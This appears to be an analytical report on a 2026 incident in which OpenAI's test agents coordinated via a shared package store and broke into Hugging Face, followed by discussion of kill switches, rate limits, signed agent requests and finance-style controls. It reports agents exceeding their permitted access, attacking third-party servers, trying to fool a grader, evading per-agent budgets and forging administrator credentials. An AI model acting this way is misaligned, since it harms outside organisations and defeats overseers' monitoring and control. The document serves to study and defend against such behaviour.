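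In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

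Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstruct what the agents did. Two of the three work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but they all installed software from the same internal package store, where some noticed traces of the others. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in the store. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

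They were trying to pass the test. They had worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task, but they believed the grader would also check how they had found the code. They hoped data on Hugging Face would show them how to fool the grader. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials. Early the next morning, it found a way to read files on the company's servers, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands there. About 700 agents joined the attack. They eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

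The investigators had access to about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, far too many to read in their six days at OpenAI's offices. They relied on AI agents for much of the analysis and found several errors in it, so their counts are estimates. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though the investigators say the report notes any important removals.

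### Why limits on each agent did not help

Each agent's budget determined how long it could run. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newer agent, which had the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent assigned work to hundreds of others. The budgets limited individual agents, but the project could continue as long as one agent could hand its work to another.

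A cap on messages would have had to be very strict to restrict most of the agents. The 70,000 messages and files over five days average about 58 per agent, or one every two hours. The agents split their files into many fragments, and counting each fragment separately gives about 1.1 million entries, which is still only about one per agent every eight minutes. A looser cap might have caught the agents that posted much more than average, but the rest could have kept posting.

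The total number of writes was far more suspicious than any single agent's share. A package store is meant for fetching software, so 1.1 million new entries in five days is strange. The store's operator could set an alarm on total writes, which would work without anyone knowing which agents were cooperating.

### How long it took to notice

The two investigations give the following sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
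|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first known message for other agents in the package store |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the messages, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents causes an outage of the store |
| 7 July | OpenAI approves a restart of the tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up new message boards in the rebuilt store |
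| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July, 01:30 UTC | Many of the agents stop at the same time |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out those that remain |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads it to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the break-in |

Hugging Face needed about two days to shut the agents out. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the break-in and 68 days after the first message, and it was about agents breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, not the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* records that on 17 July, after Hugging Face announced a breach, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

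Most of the agents in the attack stopped at 01:30 on 12 July, and nobody has explained why. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them, because so many stopped at once and none had discussed running out of budget then. OpenAI's alert came a week later, so this was presumably not a response to the attack. If the agents had kept running, Hugging Face would have had many more to deal with on 13 July.

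OpenAI had noticed some of the signs much earlier but hadn't recognised what they meant. The staff who handled the July outage found a security flaw, fixed it and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the messages. Their leaders didn't know about the message board. The first agents in the new round of tests started at about 21:00 on 7 July, and by 17:00 the next day some were communicating again. At Knight Capital, too, warnings had reached staff before the losses began.

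OpenAI has software that monitors the agents' written reasoning, but it was not running during these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had already improved the software with hindsight, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar kind of attack.

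### Thirty-five seconds after the order

OpenAI published its wider plans in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. They include a central system, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, that tracks every job running a model on its research computers. The system halts the model's output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to stop or pause a job. It also halts output if Control Room itself fails. This is the safer default, but it means a fault in one system can interrupt all of OpenAI's research.

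In the formula for harm before a stop, those 35 seconds are only the last part of the time to stop. If 700 agents each took one harmful action every two minutes, roughly the pace of Cursor's fleet, and people took a day to notice, the agents would take about 500,000 harmful actions in that time. OpenAI's new rules for the most severe alerts give responders 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

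| Stage | Time | Actions in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 24 hours | 504,000 |
| Deciding | 30 minutes | 10,500 |
| Halting | 35 seconds | about 200 |

An instant halt would prevent about 200 actions, or 0.04% of the total, while noticing one hour sooner would prevent 21,000. The benefit of noticing sooner is even larger than these counts suggest, because later actions could do much more damage. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of Hugging Face's servers.

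A fast halt is still worth having because, if monitoring software raises an alarm within seconds, the other two stages cause most of the delay. A company with no central switch could spend hours finding every job. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all jobs using the family of models behind the attack, but it later found another version running and stopped it on 29 July.

Some halts are now automatic. OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and the job stops if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). That is a good trigger because a model in training has no legitimate reason to be online. OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for other severe problems too, but those are harder to recognise.

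False alarms limit how many jobs an automatic pause should stop. Suppose a company runs 10,000 jobs a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand. Pausing only the flagged jobs would interrupt ten harmless jobs a day, which is tolerable if each resumes after a quick check. If every alarm stopped all jobs, hardly any work would get done, and staff would soon switch the monitor off. It therefore makes sense to pause a single job automatically but require stronger evidence before stopping everything.

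Control Room covers only OpenAI's research computers, so it cannot stop another developer's agents. Halting a model's output also does not end programs the model has already started on someone else's server.

### Agents that make the same choice separately

Copies of a model can behave alike without communicating. The agent that started the main message board in July did not know that others had set up a different one about five hours earlier. Two agents also separately invented personal mailboxes on the board. Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents easily understood each other's cryptic messages because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

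Many firms may build trading agents on the same few models, feed them the same news and prices, and give them similar instructions to limit losses. If one of these models misreads a central bank's statement as a sign of crisis, the agents built on it may all try to sell within seconds. An update to a model could also change the behaviour of many firms' agents on the same day. People often call such simultaneous behaviour herding, although no agent has to watch or follow another.

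A little similarity matters a great deal when there are many agents. Let N be the number of agents, p the chance that each one sells on a given morning, and ρ the correlation between any two agents' decisions. The average number of sellers is N × p, and the standard deviation around that average is

√(N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ])

With 1,000 agents and a 10% chance each, 100 sell on an average morning:

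| Correlation ρ | Average number of sellers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 31 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 95 |
| 1 | 100 | 300 |

If the agents decide independently, a morning with 200 sellers will practically never happen. With a correlation of 0.1, 200 sellers is only about one standard deviation above the average. With a correlation of 1, nobody sells on nine mornings out of ten and all 1,000 sell on the other. Each agent sells equally often whatever the correlation, so a firm that tested only its own agent could not tell how correlated it was with the others. A limit on each agent's orders would not detect the correlation either.

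The correlation between real trading agents could be low, because firms hold different shares, have different risk limits and may have research that others lack. Copies of the same model also don't always agree. In July, some agents found the message board, read what the others were doing and declined to join, and a few acted to obstruct the attack. But most of the agents active on the board at its height took part. If a market can absorb the sales of only a fifth of its agents, it won't be protected if only a few disagree.

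### What the Bank of England is considering

Breeden (2026) discussed this risk for the Bank of England in *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June. In her account, trading firms so far seem to give autonomous AI mainly research and other operational work that carries less risk, though this could change quickly. If agents respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers, they could make prices more volatile when markets are already under stress.

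The Bank is experimenting with simulations alongside the Bundesbank (Germany's central bank) and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. In Project Logos, they observe agents built on language models in a simulated financial market to find out which aspects of an agent's design could cause herding.

Simulation suits this question because researchers can rerun the same bad day with one change, such as a different model or different instructions, which is impossible in a real market. But a simulated market contains only the participants and rules its designers put in. Breeden mentions evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use, so agents that trade steadily in a simulation might not do so with real money.

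Breeden said the work could explore whether markets need safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She did not say that the Bank had decided to build such safeguards. She also asked whether markets with AI agents are resilient enough without new controls, and whether designers could build public policy aims into the agents' objectives.

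A switch that stopped only AI agents would let other investors keep trading, unlike existing trading halts, but an exchange would have to know which orders came from agents. To stop only the agents using a faulty model, it would also need to know which model each agent used. EU rules require trading firms to know which algorithm sent each order, but an algorithm's name may not reveal that twenty firms have built their algorithms on the same model.

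### What a mass stop can break

A switch that removes AI agents from a market removes their buying as well as their selling. Suppose these orders are waiting at prices close to the last trade:

| | Shares to sell | Shares to buy | Excess to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents | 200,000 | 300,000 | none |
| Everyone else | 300,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Total | 500,000 | 450,000 | 50,000 |

With the agents present, sell orders exceed buy orders by 50,000 shares. If the exchange stops the agents, the gap triples to 150,000 shares and the price will probably fall further. Stopping them would reduce the gap only if they were selling more than they were buying, which could change from one minute to the next. A halt for everyone avoids this problem because it stops buyers and sellers together, and the auction afterwards gives both time to return.

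Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also leave a mess. Suppose 2,000 agents each book a trip every ten minutes, and for 30 seconds of each booking the agent has paid for the flight but not reserved the hotel. By Little's law, the average number of trips in that state at any moment is

(2,000 ÷ 600 seconds) × 30 seconds = 100

A mass stop would therefore leave about 100 travellers with a flight and no hotel. If each case took a member of staff 15 minutes to sort out, the total would be 25 hours. Databases usually prevent this kind of problem by grouping steps so that either all of them take effect or none do. This is difficult when the steps involve separate companies, but the agent can at least keep a record of what it has done and how to undo it. A system can also let agents cancel or reverse actions during a stop while refusing new ones, much as some kill switches at trading firms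 allow orders that reduce risk. Even this exception may be unsafe for agents that are carrying out an attack, because they could misuse whatever access remains.

Restarting also needs care. If all 2,000 agents resume in the same second, they create a thundering herd of requests, and many will act on outdated plans. For example, the flight may have gone up in price, or the user may have booked the hotel by hand. OpenAI chose to approve its models' return job by job, with restrictions and a review of each job.

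The July shutdown disrupted training at OpenAI even though few people depended on the main model involved. An internal research model used by a small number of OpenAI staff accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and OpenAI could lock it away without cutting off any customers. But the company also shut down the service that ran containers (isolated workspaces for programs) for training, and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

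The other 5% or so used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. Halting every copy of that model would have disrupted customers who had nothing to do with the attack. It would also have interrupted the investigation, because Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to search the records. They say they could not have done similar work in the time they had without AI. Companies that rely on one model for ordinary work and security monitoring could lose both in a halt, when they most need the monitoring. They could keep a second model ready, preferably from another developer.

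Breeden raises a similar question about cyber attacks on banks. She asks whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems, or arrangements for one institution to take over another's basic functions. The same precautions would help if a bank had to switch off its agents, though staff who no longer do the work by hand may be a poor backup.

A stop can also shift work elsewhere. In August, OpenAI moved a model called Astra to a more secure environment because early evidence suggested it might have dangerous hacking abilities. The Next Web reports that computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, while the amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the drop. Those figures imply that total use fell by only about 2%. This was fine for OpenAI's purpose, since the other models were presumably less dangerous.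 But an operator that stopped one group of agents to relieve an overloaded server might find that deployers had sent others in their place.

### Agents, credentials or the target

People facing a group of harmful agents can stop the agents, revoke the credentials they use or close the system they are attacking. Different organisations usually control each of these:

| Measure | Who can usually do it | What may continue | Who else it affects |
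|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agents | Developer or deployer | Programs that the agents have started elsewhere | Customers using the same agents |
| Revoke credentials | Whoever issued them | The agents, which may look for another way in | People and programs that share the credentials |
| Close the target | The system's operator | The agents, which may attack other systems | Everyone who uses the system |

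Hugging Face could revoke credentials without knowing whose agents were using them. This was a large advantage because OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until a week after the lockout. But the agents that lost access kept running. One assumed a refused connection meant the service was busy and decided to wait. Another considered creating a new credential to replace one that had expired. Losing access to one target does not make a group of agents harmless. In the following days, agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems, though OpenAI says the two attacks were separate.

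Revoking a credential works badly if agents can make more. Agents at OpenAI had obtained the signing key that the package store used to confirm that administrators' credentials were genuine. On 19 July, agents using a different model found the key in material that the earlier agents had left in the store, and used it to give themselves administrator access. Stopping every agent in the first group would not have prevented this, because someone also had to replace the key and clear out what the group had left behind. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 areas of the store that agents had used to exchange messages.

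Closing the target is the surest way to protect it, but also the most disruptive. OpenAI could remove the package store from its research environment because the affected users were its own staff. Closing the whole Hugging Face site would have stopped much legitimate work. An operator can often close only part of a service, for example by turning off the function under attack or by letting users read but not write. A read-only package store would have prevented new messages in July, though agents could still have read the old ones.

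The operator under attack should usually act first, because it can see the damage and doesn't have to identify the sender. It should also contact the developer as soon as it can, since only the developer or deployer can stop the agents from moving on to another target. In July, that contact depended on the two companies comparing the credentials each had found. Being able to trace an agent to its deployer within minutes would probably have saved more time than any improvement on 35 seconds.

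## Which systems need limits, and what makes a limit work

Most shared systems will never face anything like the break-in at Hugging Face, and the right throttle for everyday agent traffic differs from one system to another. A three-day wait suits a new software package but would make most online payments useless. Five questions help an operator choose:

1. Can someone undo a wrong action? If so, the operator can let actions through and correct mistakes afterwards. Otherwise it has to check or delay them in advance.
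2. Does the harm fall on others? A deployer whose agent wastes only the deployer's money has good reason to set a budget. If strangers bear the loss, the limit has to be one that the deployer can't switch off.
3. Can capacity grow as fast as demand? An operator can buy servers, but it can't buy experienced volunteer reviewers.
4. Can the operator tell who is acting? If it can't, it has to limit everyone together or risk limiting the wrong people.
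5. Is delay cheap for ordinary users?

The last question has a rough numerical form. Let p be the share of actions that are harmful, H the loss that a delay prevents in each harmful case, and d the cost of waiting in each harmless one. Delaying everyone is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × d

Suppose one package release in 10,000 is malicious, and a wait prevents $100,000 of damage from each malicious release. The wait then pays for itself if delaying a harmless release costs less than about $10 on average. For ordinary code uploads, a wait prevents much less damage because a project can usually restore its earlier version, so even a short wait may cost too much.

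The table gives typical answers, and individual services will differ:

| System | Can someone undo it? | Harm to others? | Can capacity keep up? | Is the actor known? | Is delay cheap? | Controls that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package downloads | Nothing to undo at the registry | Cost and slower service | Yes, if someone pays | Rarely | No, except for new versions | Price for heavy users, rate limit |
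| Package publishing | No, once others install it | Yes, severe | Storage yes, checking slowly | By account, which a thief can use | Usually | Delay, kill switch for an account, brief halt during a worm |
| Code hosting | Mostly | Mainly through outages | Machines yes, reviewers no | Mostly | No for uploads, often for review | Capacity, rate limit, cap on open pull requests |
| Public APIs | Depends on the request | Mainly through overload | Usually | By key | For background work | Rate limit weighted by cost, price |
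| Vulnerability reports | No, once details are public | Yes | No | Weakly | Only for minor flaws | Rate limit for bulk senders, deposit |
| Payments | Sometimes | Partly | Usually | Usually | For large or unusual payments | Cap on amounts, delay, kill switch for an account |
| Domain or certificate registration | Partly | Yes, if fraudulent | Usually | By account or domain | For new names, less so for renewals | Rate limit, price |

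Package publishing has the strongest case for a delay, because malicious code harms strangers and most users can wait for a new version. It is also the only system here where a halt for everyone seems sensible. When a worm spreads through stolen credentials, the registry can't tell which publishers' accounts are compromised, and a few hours without new releases would hurt few people. A payment system's operator usually knows whose account to freeze, and halting the whole system would stop wages and rent along with the fraud.

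### A service built for machines

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, issues free digital certificates, which browsers use to check that they have reached the genuine website and to encrypt the connection. Software on a web server requests a certificate, proves that it controls the domain name and installs the certificate, usually with no person involved on either side. The service has therefore had to deal with faulty programs from the start.

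Let's Encrypt's *Rate Limits* sets out several token buckets, each of which counts something different:

| What it counts | Maximum burst | Refill |
|---|---|---|
| New accounts from one ordinary (IPv4) address | 10 | One every 18 minutes |
| Certificate orders from one account | 300 | One every 36 seconds |
| New certificates for one registered domain | 50 | One every 202 minutes |
| Certificates for exactly the same set of names | 5 | One every 34 hours |
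| Failed checks of one name by one account | 5 | One every 12 minutes |

The limit on orders is generous enough for one account to maintain 144,000 certificates, if it renews each one after 60 days and spreads the orders evenly, according to a software developer's calculation in the forum thread *New Orders per Account rate limit reasoning*. The limit on identical certificates is deliberately low, so a faulty program that keeps reinstalling itself will hit it after five attempts, before using up much of the allowance for its whole domain.

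A rate limit works best when it applies to something that users can't multiply cheaply. One address can open 80 accounts a day, so a limit on each account would be easy to get round. The limit for a registered domain counts orders from all accounts, so opening more accounts doesn't raise it, and registering another domain costs money.

Let's Encrypt also looks for programs that fail slowly and never stop. A separate bucket holds 1,152 failures for each name, regains one a day and refills completely after a success. A program that fails f times a day therefore empties it in

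1,152 / (f − 1) days

Two failures a day lead to a pause after more than three years, while 120 a day, the most the hourly limit allows, lead to one after about ten days. The account then can't request certificates for that name until its owner visits a web page and lifts the pause. This resembles the repeated-execution limit at a trading firm, where an authorised person has to switch a strategy back on. But an AI agent with a browser could presumably lift the pause itself, so resumed requests no longer prove that a person has looked into the problem.

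The most useful idea may be the exemption for renewals. Programs that support a system called ARI regularly ask the server when to renew, which lets Let's Encrypt spread renewals out and avoid a surge of simultaneous requests. When the time comes, the program names the certificate it is replacing, and its order doesn't count towards any rate limit. Each certificate qualifies for only one such replacement, so a program can't abuse the exemption by naming the same one repeatedly.

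Let's Encrypt lets developers test their software in a separate environment with much higher limits, so a bug there doesn't use up the real allowance. When a program exceeds a limit, the error message includes the time when it can try again. Let's Encrypt reports that certificate renewals almost never hit a limit, but doesn't give figures.

Other operators can copy much of this, but Let's Encrypt has an unusually easy job. It issues one kind of product, can automatically check who controls a domain, and knows weeks ahead when most renewals are due. A code host can't predict what an agent will upload next or check automatically whether anyone needs it.

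### Knowing who is acting

A stock exchange takes orders only from its members, and a broker that is a member has to control the orders it passes on for customers. If a program causes trouble, the exchange knows which firm to call. Even so, US regulators took almost five years to charge Navinder Sarao over his orders on the day of the Flash Crash.

A website can often identify a sender only by its internet address and the software's stated name, which anyone can fake. Nottingham (2026) explains in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* that sites mostly deal with excessive traffic by blocking addresses, which also shuts out anyone who shares them, as at Maven Central. The blocks often outlast the problem, and the people affected may never learn why they were blocked. An agent that moves to a new address also loses any good reputation it had, which puts small developers who rent cloud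 servers at a disadvantage.

API keys are more precise, but a deployer can share one key among many agents or obtain many keys for one task. The deployer also has to arrange a key with each service in advance, which is impractical for an agent that may visit any website.

### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposal for agents to sign their requests. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group for it on 23 October 2025. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how it would work. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which delivers pages and filters traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google.

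1. The company behind an agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address.
2. The agent uses the private key to sign each request. The signature covers at least the name of the site it is visiting and the address of the public key, and carries an expiry time, ideally no more than 24 hours away.
3. The site fetches the public key on the agent's first visit and keeps a copy for later ones.
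4. If the signature is valid, the site counts the request towards the limit for that key's web address.

The company can replace its keys without losing its reputation, because the site ties that reputation to the company's web address, not its key. But if a signature covers only the site's name, a thief who copies it can reuse it for any page there until it expires. Signing the exact page and type of request reduces this risk. A stolen private key is worse, since sites may accept signatures made with it until they next refresh their copy of the published keys.

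The system also adds a new way to fail. If the server with an agent company's public keys goes down, sites whose copies expire during the outage can no longer identify the company's agents. If sites all retry at the same time, they could overload the server, so Meunier and Major recommend random delays and exponential backoff.

A valid signature doesn't show whether the agent is well-behaved, who is using it or whether that person authorised the request. An agent can also abandon one web address and set up another. Meunier and Major designed the system for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

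New identities can even be free. Someone who owns example.com can create agent1.example.com, agent2.example.com and more, each with its own keys. If a site gives every new identity 1,000 requests a day, 100 of them would get 100,000. The site could avoid this by applying one limit to the whole registered domain, as Let's Encrypt does. It should also start newcomers on a small allowance and raise it as they behave well, so that anyone who abandons an established identity loses the larger allowance.

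#### Who uses it

The blog post *web-bot-auth* reports that OpenAI signs requests from Operator, its web-browsing agent, and that Google is experimenting with signatures. Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud firewall and the hosting company Vercel can check the signatures. We can't tell from this list what share of agent requests are signed.

The standard is late. The *Web Bot Auth* charter set April 2026 as the target for sending the technical specifications to the IETF's steering group for approval, but Meunier and Major's draft was still with the working group on 1 September.

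The charter also leaves out many of the systems in the table above. It covers websites that mainly serve people and excludes APIs and services through which agents talk to each other. A package registry could still adopt the same kind of signature, but this working group is not writing a standard for that use.

Many agents won't sign. One way to recognise them is fingerprinting, which infers the software behind a visit from the traces it leaves. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) presents a framework that combines several layers of this evidence to attribute web agents. Fingerprinting doesn't need the agent's cooperation, but a developer may defeat it by changing how the agent behaves, and a mistaken match could block an innocent person. It is better suited to deciding which traffic to investigate than to justifying a month-long block.

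### What identification costs

An agent that signs every request with its own key lets websites recognise it each time. If the agent works for one person, websites could link that person's reading, shopping and medical searches. Meunier and Major therefore prefer keys that represent a company or service and warn against tying keys to individuals.

Shared keys protect privacy but make limits less precise. Suppose a company uses one key to sign requests from a million users' agents, and a site allows that key 10,000 requests a second. If a faulty group of agents sends 9,000 requests a second, all the other agents have to share the remaining 1,000. The site can measure only the company's total, so the company has to find and slow the faulty group itself. Brokers have a similar duty to control their customers' orders.

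Openness is harder to protect. Nottingham describes a concern that authentication could start out optional and become required on much of the web, making it harder to launch new bots. Sites would also gain more power to block software that people use to read pages in their own way, such as accessibility tools. But some bots belong to companies far more powerful than the sites they visit, so anonymity doesn't always protect the weaker side.

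Singh (2026) points out that the current drafts expect each agent operator to host its own keys, although individuals and small operators run a large and growing number of agents. Running a key server is an extra burden for hobbyists. Hosting companies could do it for them, but those companies would then help decide whose agents websites trust. Cloudflare already has some of this influence, because an agent qualifies for Cloudflare's "signed agents" category only if it signs its requests and follows the company's policy (*The age of agents*).

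#### Limits without names

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way to limit each agent without revealing which one it is. The agent registers with an organisation called an anchor, which might check that the agent's owner is a real company or charge a $100 fee. The anchor then gives the agent a signed endorsement.

When the agent visits a new site, it proves that it has a valid endorsement and hasn't already used it there during the current period. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving that something is true without revealing anything else. The site then issues a credential that allows, for example, 1,000 requests. The site learns which anchor approved the agent, but can't use the credential to tell the agent from the anchor's other customers or to link the agent's visits.

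The proof includes a code to prevent an agent from collecting several credentials. The code stays the same for one endorsement at one site during one period, but it has to differ between sites, or an agent couldn't use its endorsement at more than one. Rescorla and Barnes note that the underlying protocol doesn't yet seem to do this. They also caution that their design has had little security analysis.

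Anyone who wants more requests can still buy more endorsements. If each endorsement costs $100 and each credential allows 1,000 requests a day, making 100,000 requests a day would take 100 endorsements and cost $10,000. That would discourage wasteful crawling, but a well-funded attacker could easily afford it. A free endorsement with weak checks would discourage almost no one.

Anonymous credentials work well for reading web pages, where the site's operator mainly wants to limit load, but they are poorly suited to publishing packages. A registry that discovers malware needs to block the publisher and examine its other releases, and Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that their system doesn't support blocking or auditing individual bots. Operators could let anonymous agents read and require a lasting identity from agents that change something other people rely on.

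### How far the comparison with finance goes

Most trading controls have a rough equivalent for agents:

| Trading control | Equivalent for agents | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | A check outside the agent that blocks actions above a set size or cost | Many harmful actions have no obvious size |
| Repeated-execution limit | A pause after a set number of actions or failures | An agent can vary a failed step so that it looks new |
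| Drop copy | The operator's log, which the deployer compares with the agent's records | One task may leave logs with many operators |
| Kill switch | Stopping the agent and revoking its credentials | Programs it has started elsewhere may continue |
| Trading halt | A period in which users can read but not change anything | No single measure shows when to start |
| Speed bump | A lottery or waiting period | It helps only if being first pays or someone uses the time to check |

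In *Useful Is Not Governable*, the newsletter writer meelod draws the broader lesson from Knight Capital's failure that once AI systems act on their own, people have to set the conditions under which they can act instead of approving each action. In June 2026, Breeden similarly said it was unrealistic to expect a person to review automated actions at the speed of agentic trading, according to Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*.

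Setting those conditions is harder for a general-purpose agent. A trading algorithm mostly sends, changes and cancels orders, so a firm can measure nearly everything it does. An agent with access to a computer's command line can do almost anything the computer allows. A limit of 100 deleted files would stop some accidents, but one of those 100 files might be the only copy of a customer database. It is safer to give such an agent a short list of permitted actions than a long list of forbidden ones.

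Incentives also differ. Knight lost its own money, but a deployer whose agent publishes a faulty package may lose nothing while thousands of other people repair their systems. The deployer therefore has less reason to pay for good controls.

#### No common price

A code host has no single number like a share index to trigger a halt, and each of the many measures it can watch may rise for harmless reasons. Suppose it watches 20 measures, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day. If the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is

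1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

A service that halted at every alarm would stop needlessly about once every five or six days. It could instead wait until several measures looked wrong at once, but it would then miss attacks that affect only one. As with OpenAI's research jobs, a single alarm is a better reason to pause one account than to stop the whole service.

#### No closing bell

Stock exchanges still close at weekends, and after a severe fall they can shut until the next trading day. Most people can wait until then to sell a share. A software service has no natural break, and other companies may need it at 3 a.m. to repair their own systems.

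Restarting is also slower. An exchange can reopen with an auction that matches a large number of waiting orders at once, but a server has to work through its backlog. Let λ be the rate at which requests arrive, μ the rate at which the server can process them and T the length of the halt. If every request waits, clearing the backlog takes

T × λ / (μ − λ)

The backlog from a 30-minute halt takes two hours to clear on a system running at 80% of capacity, and four and a half hours at 90%. In practice, many senders would give up, which would shorten the queue, but others would retry and lengthen it. A halt is therefore most disruptive on a system that is already close to full, and load shedding is usually a better first response.

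#### Many places to go

No rule like the US market-wide halts covers all code hosts or registries at once. If one of them refuses an agent's requests, the agent may find the same package on a copy of the registry, download the code from its author's website or write its own version.

Such movement can help when the problem is load, since it relieves a crowded service and another may have room, but it is dangerous when the problem is harm. If a registry blocks a malicious package but copies stay available elsewhere, an agent still trying to complete its task may install one of them. In such cases, operators need to share warnings quickly, even if each keeps its own rate limits.

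### More capacity or a higher price

When agents are doing useful work, adding capacity should come before limiting them if capacity can keep up and mistakes are easy to reverse. This applies to much of the load on code hosts, and GitHub has added a great deal of capacity. But faster machines also carry out harmful actions faster, and a registry that processes releases twice as quickly doesn't give anyone more time to detect a worm.

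Charging for use lets deployers decide what is worth paying for, and it is fair to ask heavy users to fund the servers they need. But a price that covers costs may be too low to change behaviour. At a thousandth of a cent per package download, a group of agents making 240,000 needless downloads a day would cost its deployer $2.40 a day. Paying a programmer for one hour to set up a cache would cost about as much as a month of those downloads.

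A much higher price would reduce waste but would also drive away students and volunteers, unless they had a free allowance. The operator would then have to stop heavy users from splitting themselves into many free accounts, a problem that rate limits share. Price is also a poor protection against harm, because someone who can profit from a malicious release will pay a small fee to publish it, perhaps with a stolen card.

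Web crawling shows why operators will probably need both. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) reports that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human, and that AI training accounted for 52% of requests from the crawlers it classifies by purpose in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. Cloudflare sells services for managing such traffic, and non-human traffic includes much older kinds of bot. Still, a small site can't keep buying servers for crawlers that bring it no income, and it can charge only those that identify themselves, so it needs a rate limit for the rest.

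### Limits that slow defenders

Limits can also hinder people repairing damage. Attackers may stay under a limit by spreading their requests over thousands of hijacked computers, while a security team working openly from one address hits it. Malware scanners need to download every new package, so their traffic to a registry can look much like a wasteful crawler's.

Let's Encrypt's rules show how much a good exemption matters. Suppose a company has 1,000 certificates for different parts of one domain and must replace them all after a break-in. If the domain limit applied, the company could replace 50 immediately and one every 202 minutes after that, so replacing them all would take about 133 days. Because renewals are exempt, the limit doesn't delay any of them.

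This exemption is safe because the server can check that each old certificate exists and that nobody has already used it to claim the exemption. A registry can't check security fixes this way, but it can approve known security teams in advance and let them use signed requests to claim a higher limit. Teams have to apply before an emergency, since even Let's Encrypt takes a few weeks to process requests for higher limits. The approvals should expire, because anyone who stole a team's key could use a forgotten exemption.

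When an urgent fix appears, many ordinary users will download it on the same day, and a rate limit based on normal traffic could block them just as attackers start looking for systems without the fix. These users all need the same file, which is easy to copy to many servers, so the registry can exempt that file from the rate limit for a few days and keep the limit for everything else.

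## Who should impose the limits

Several parties impose the limits on US share trading. The SEC sets duties; Rule 15c3-5, for example, requires brokers to check their customers' orders. Exchanges run the trading halts under joint plans that they write and the SEC approves. Brokers set a credit limit for each customer, and trading firms limit their own programs.

No single party could impose all the limits. The SEC mostly works from records after the event and cannot block an order within a millisecond. An exchange can, but it doesn't know what a customer is sending to other exchanges. The customer's broker may know that, but can't see what other brokers' customers are selling and has no power to halt the market. The trading firm knows best what its program is meant to do, but it also has the most to gain from a loose limit.

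Exchanges compete for orders, so one that stayed open while the others halted would take their business. Competitors that privately agree when to stop trading may also break antitrust law. US securities law deals with both problems by letting the SEC authorise or require exchanges to act together. Once the SEC has approved a plan, the exchanges in it must comply.

Brokers also have their own reasons to be careful. If a customer can't pay for the shares it bought, the broker usually has to, and regulators can take away the registration a broker needs to do business. By contrast, nobody needs a licence to run an AI agent, and the company that supplies the model doesn't automatically pay when the agent damages a package registry.

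### Who could limit agents

| Party | What it can do | What it knows | Its incentive | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Refuse requests, suspend accounts | Its own load and capacity | Keep the service running and customers paying | Can't see what an agent does elsewhere |
| Developer | Slow or stop agents that use its servers | Use by many deployers | Earns more when agents run more | Can't stop copies that others run |
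| Deployer | Set budgets and permissions | The task | Pays for use, but rarely for harm to strangers | May not be watching |
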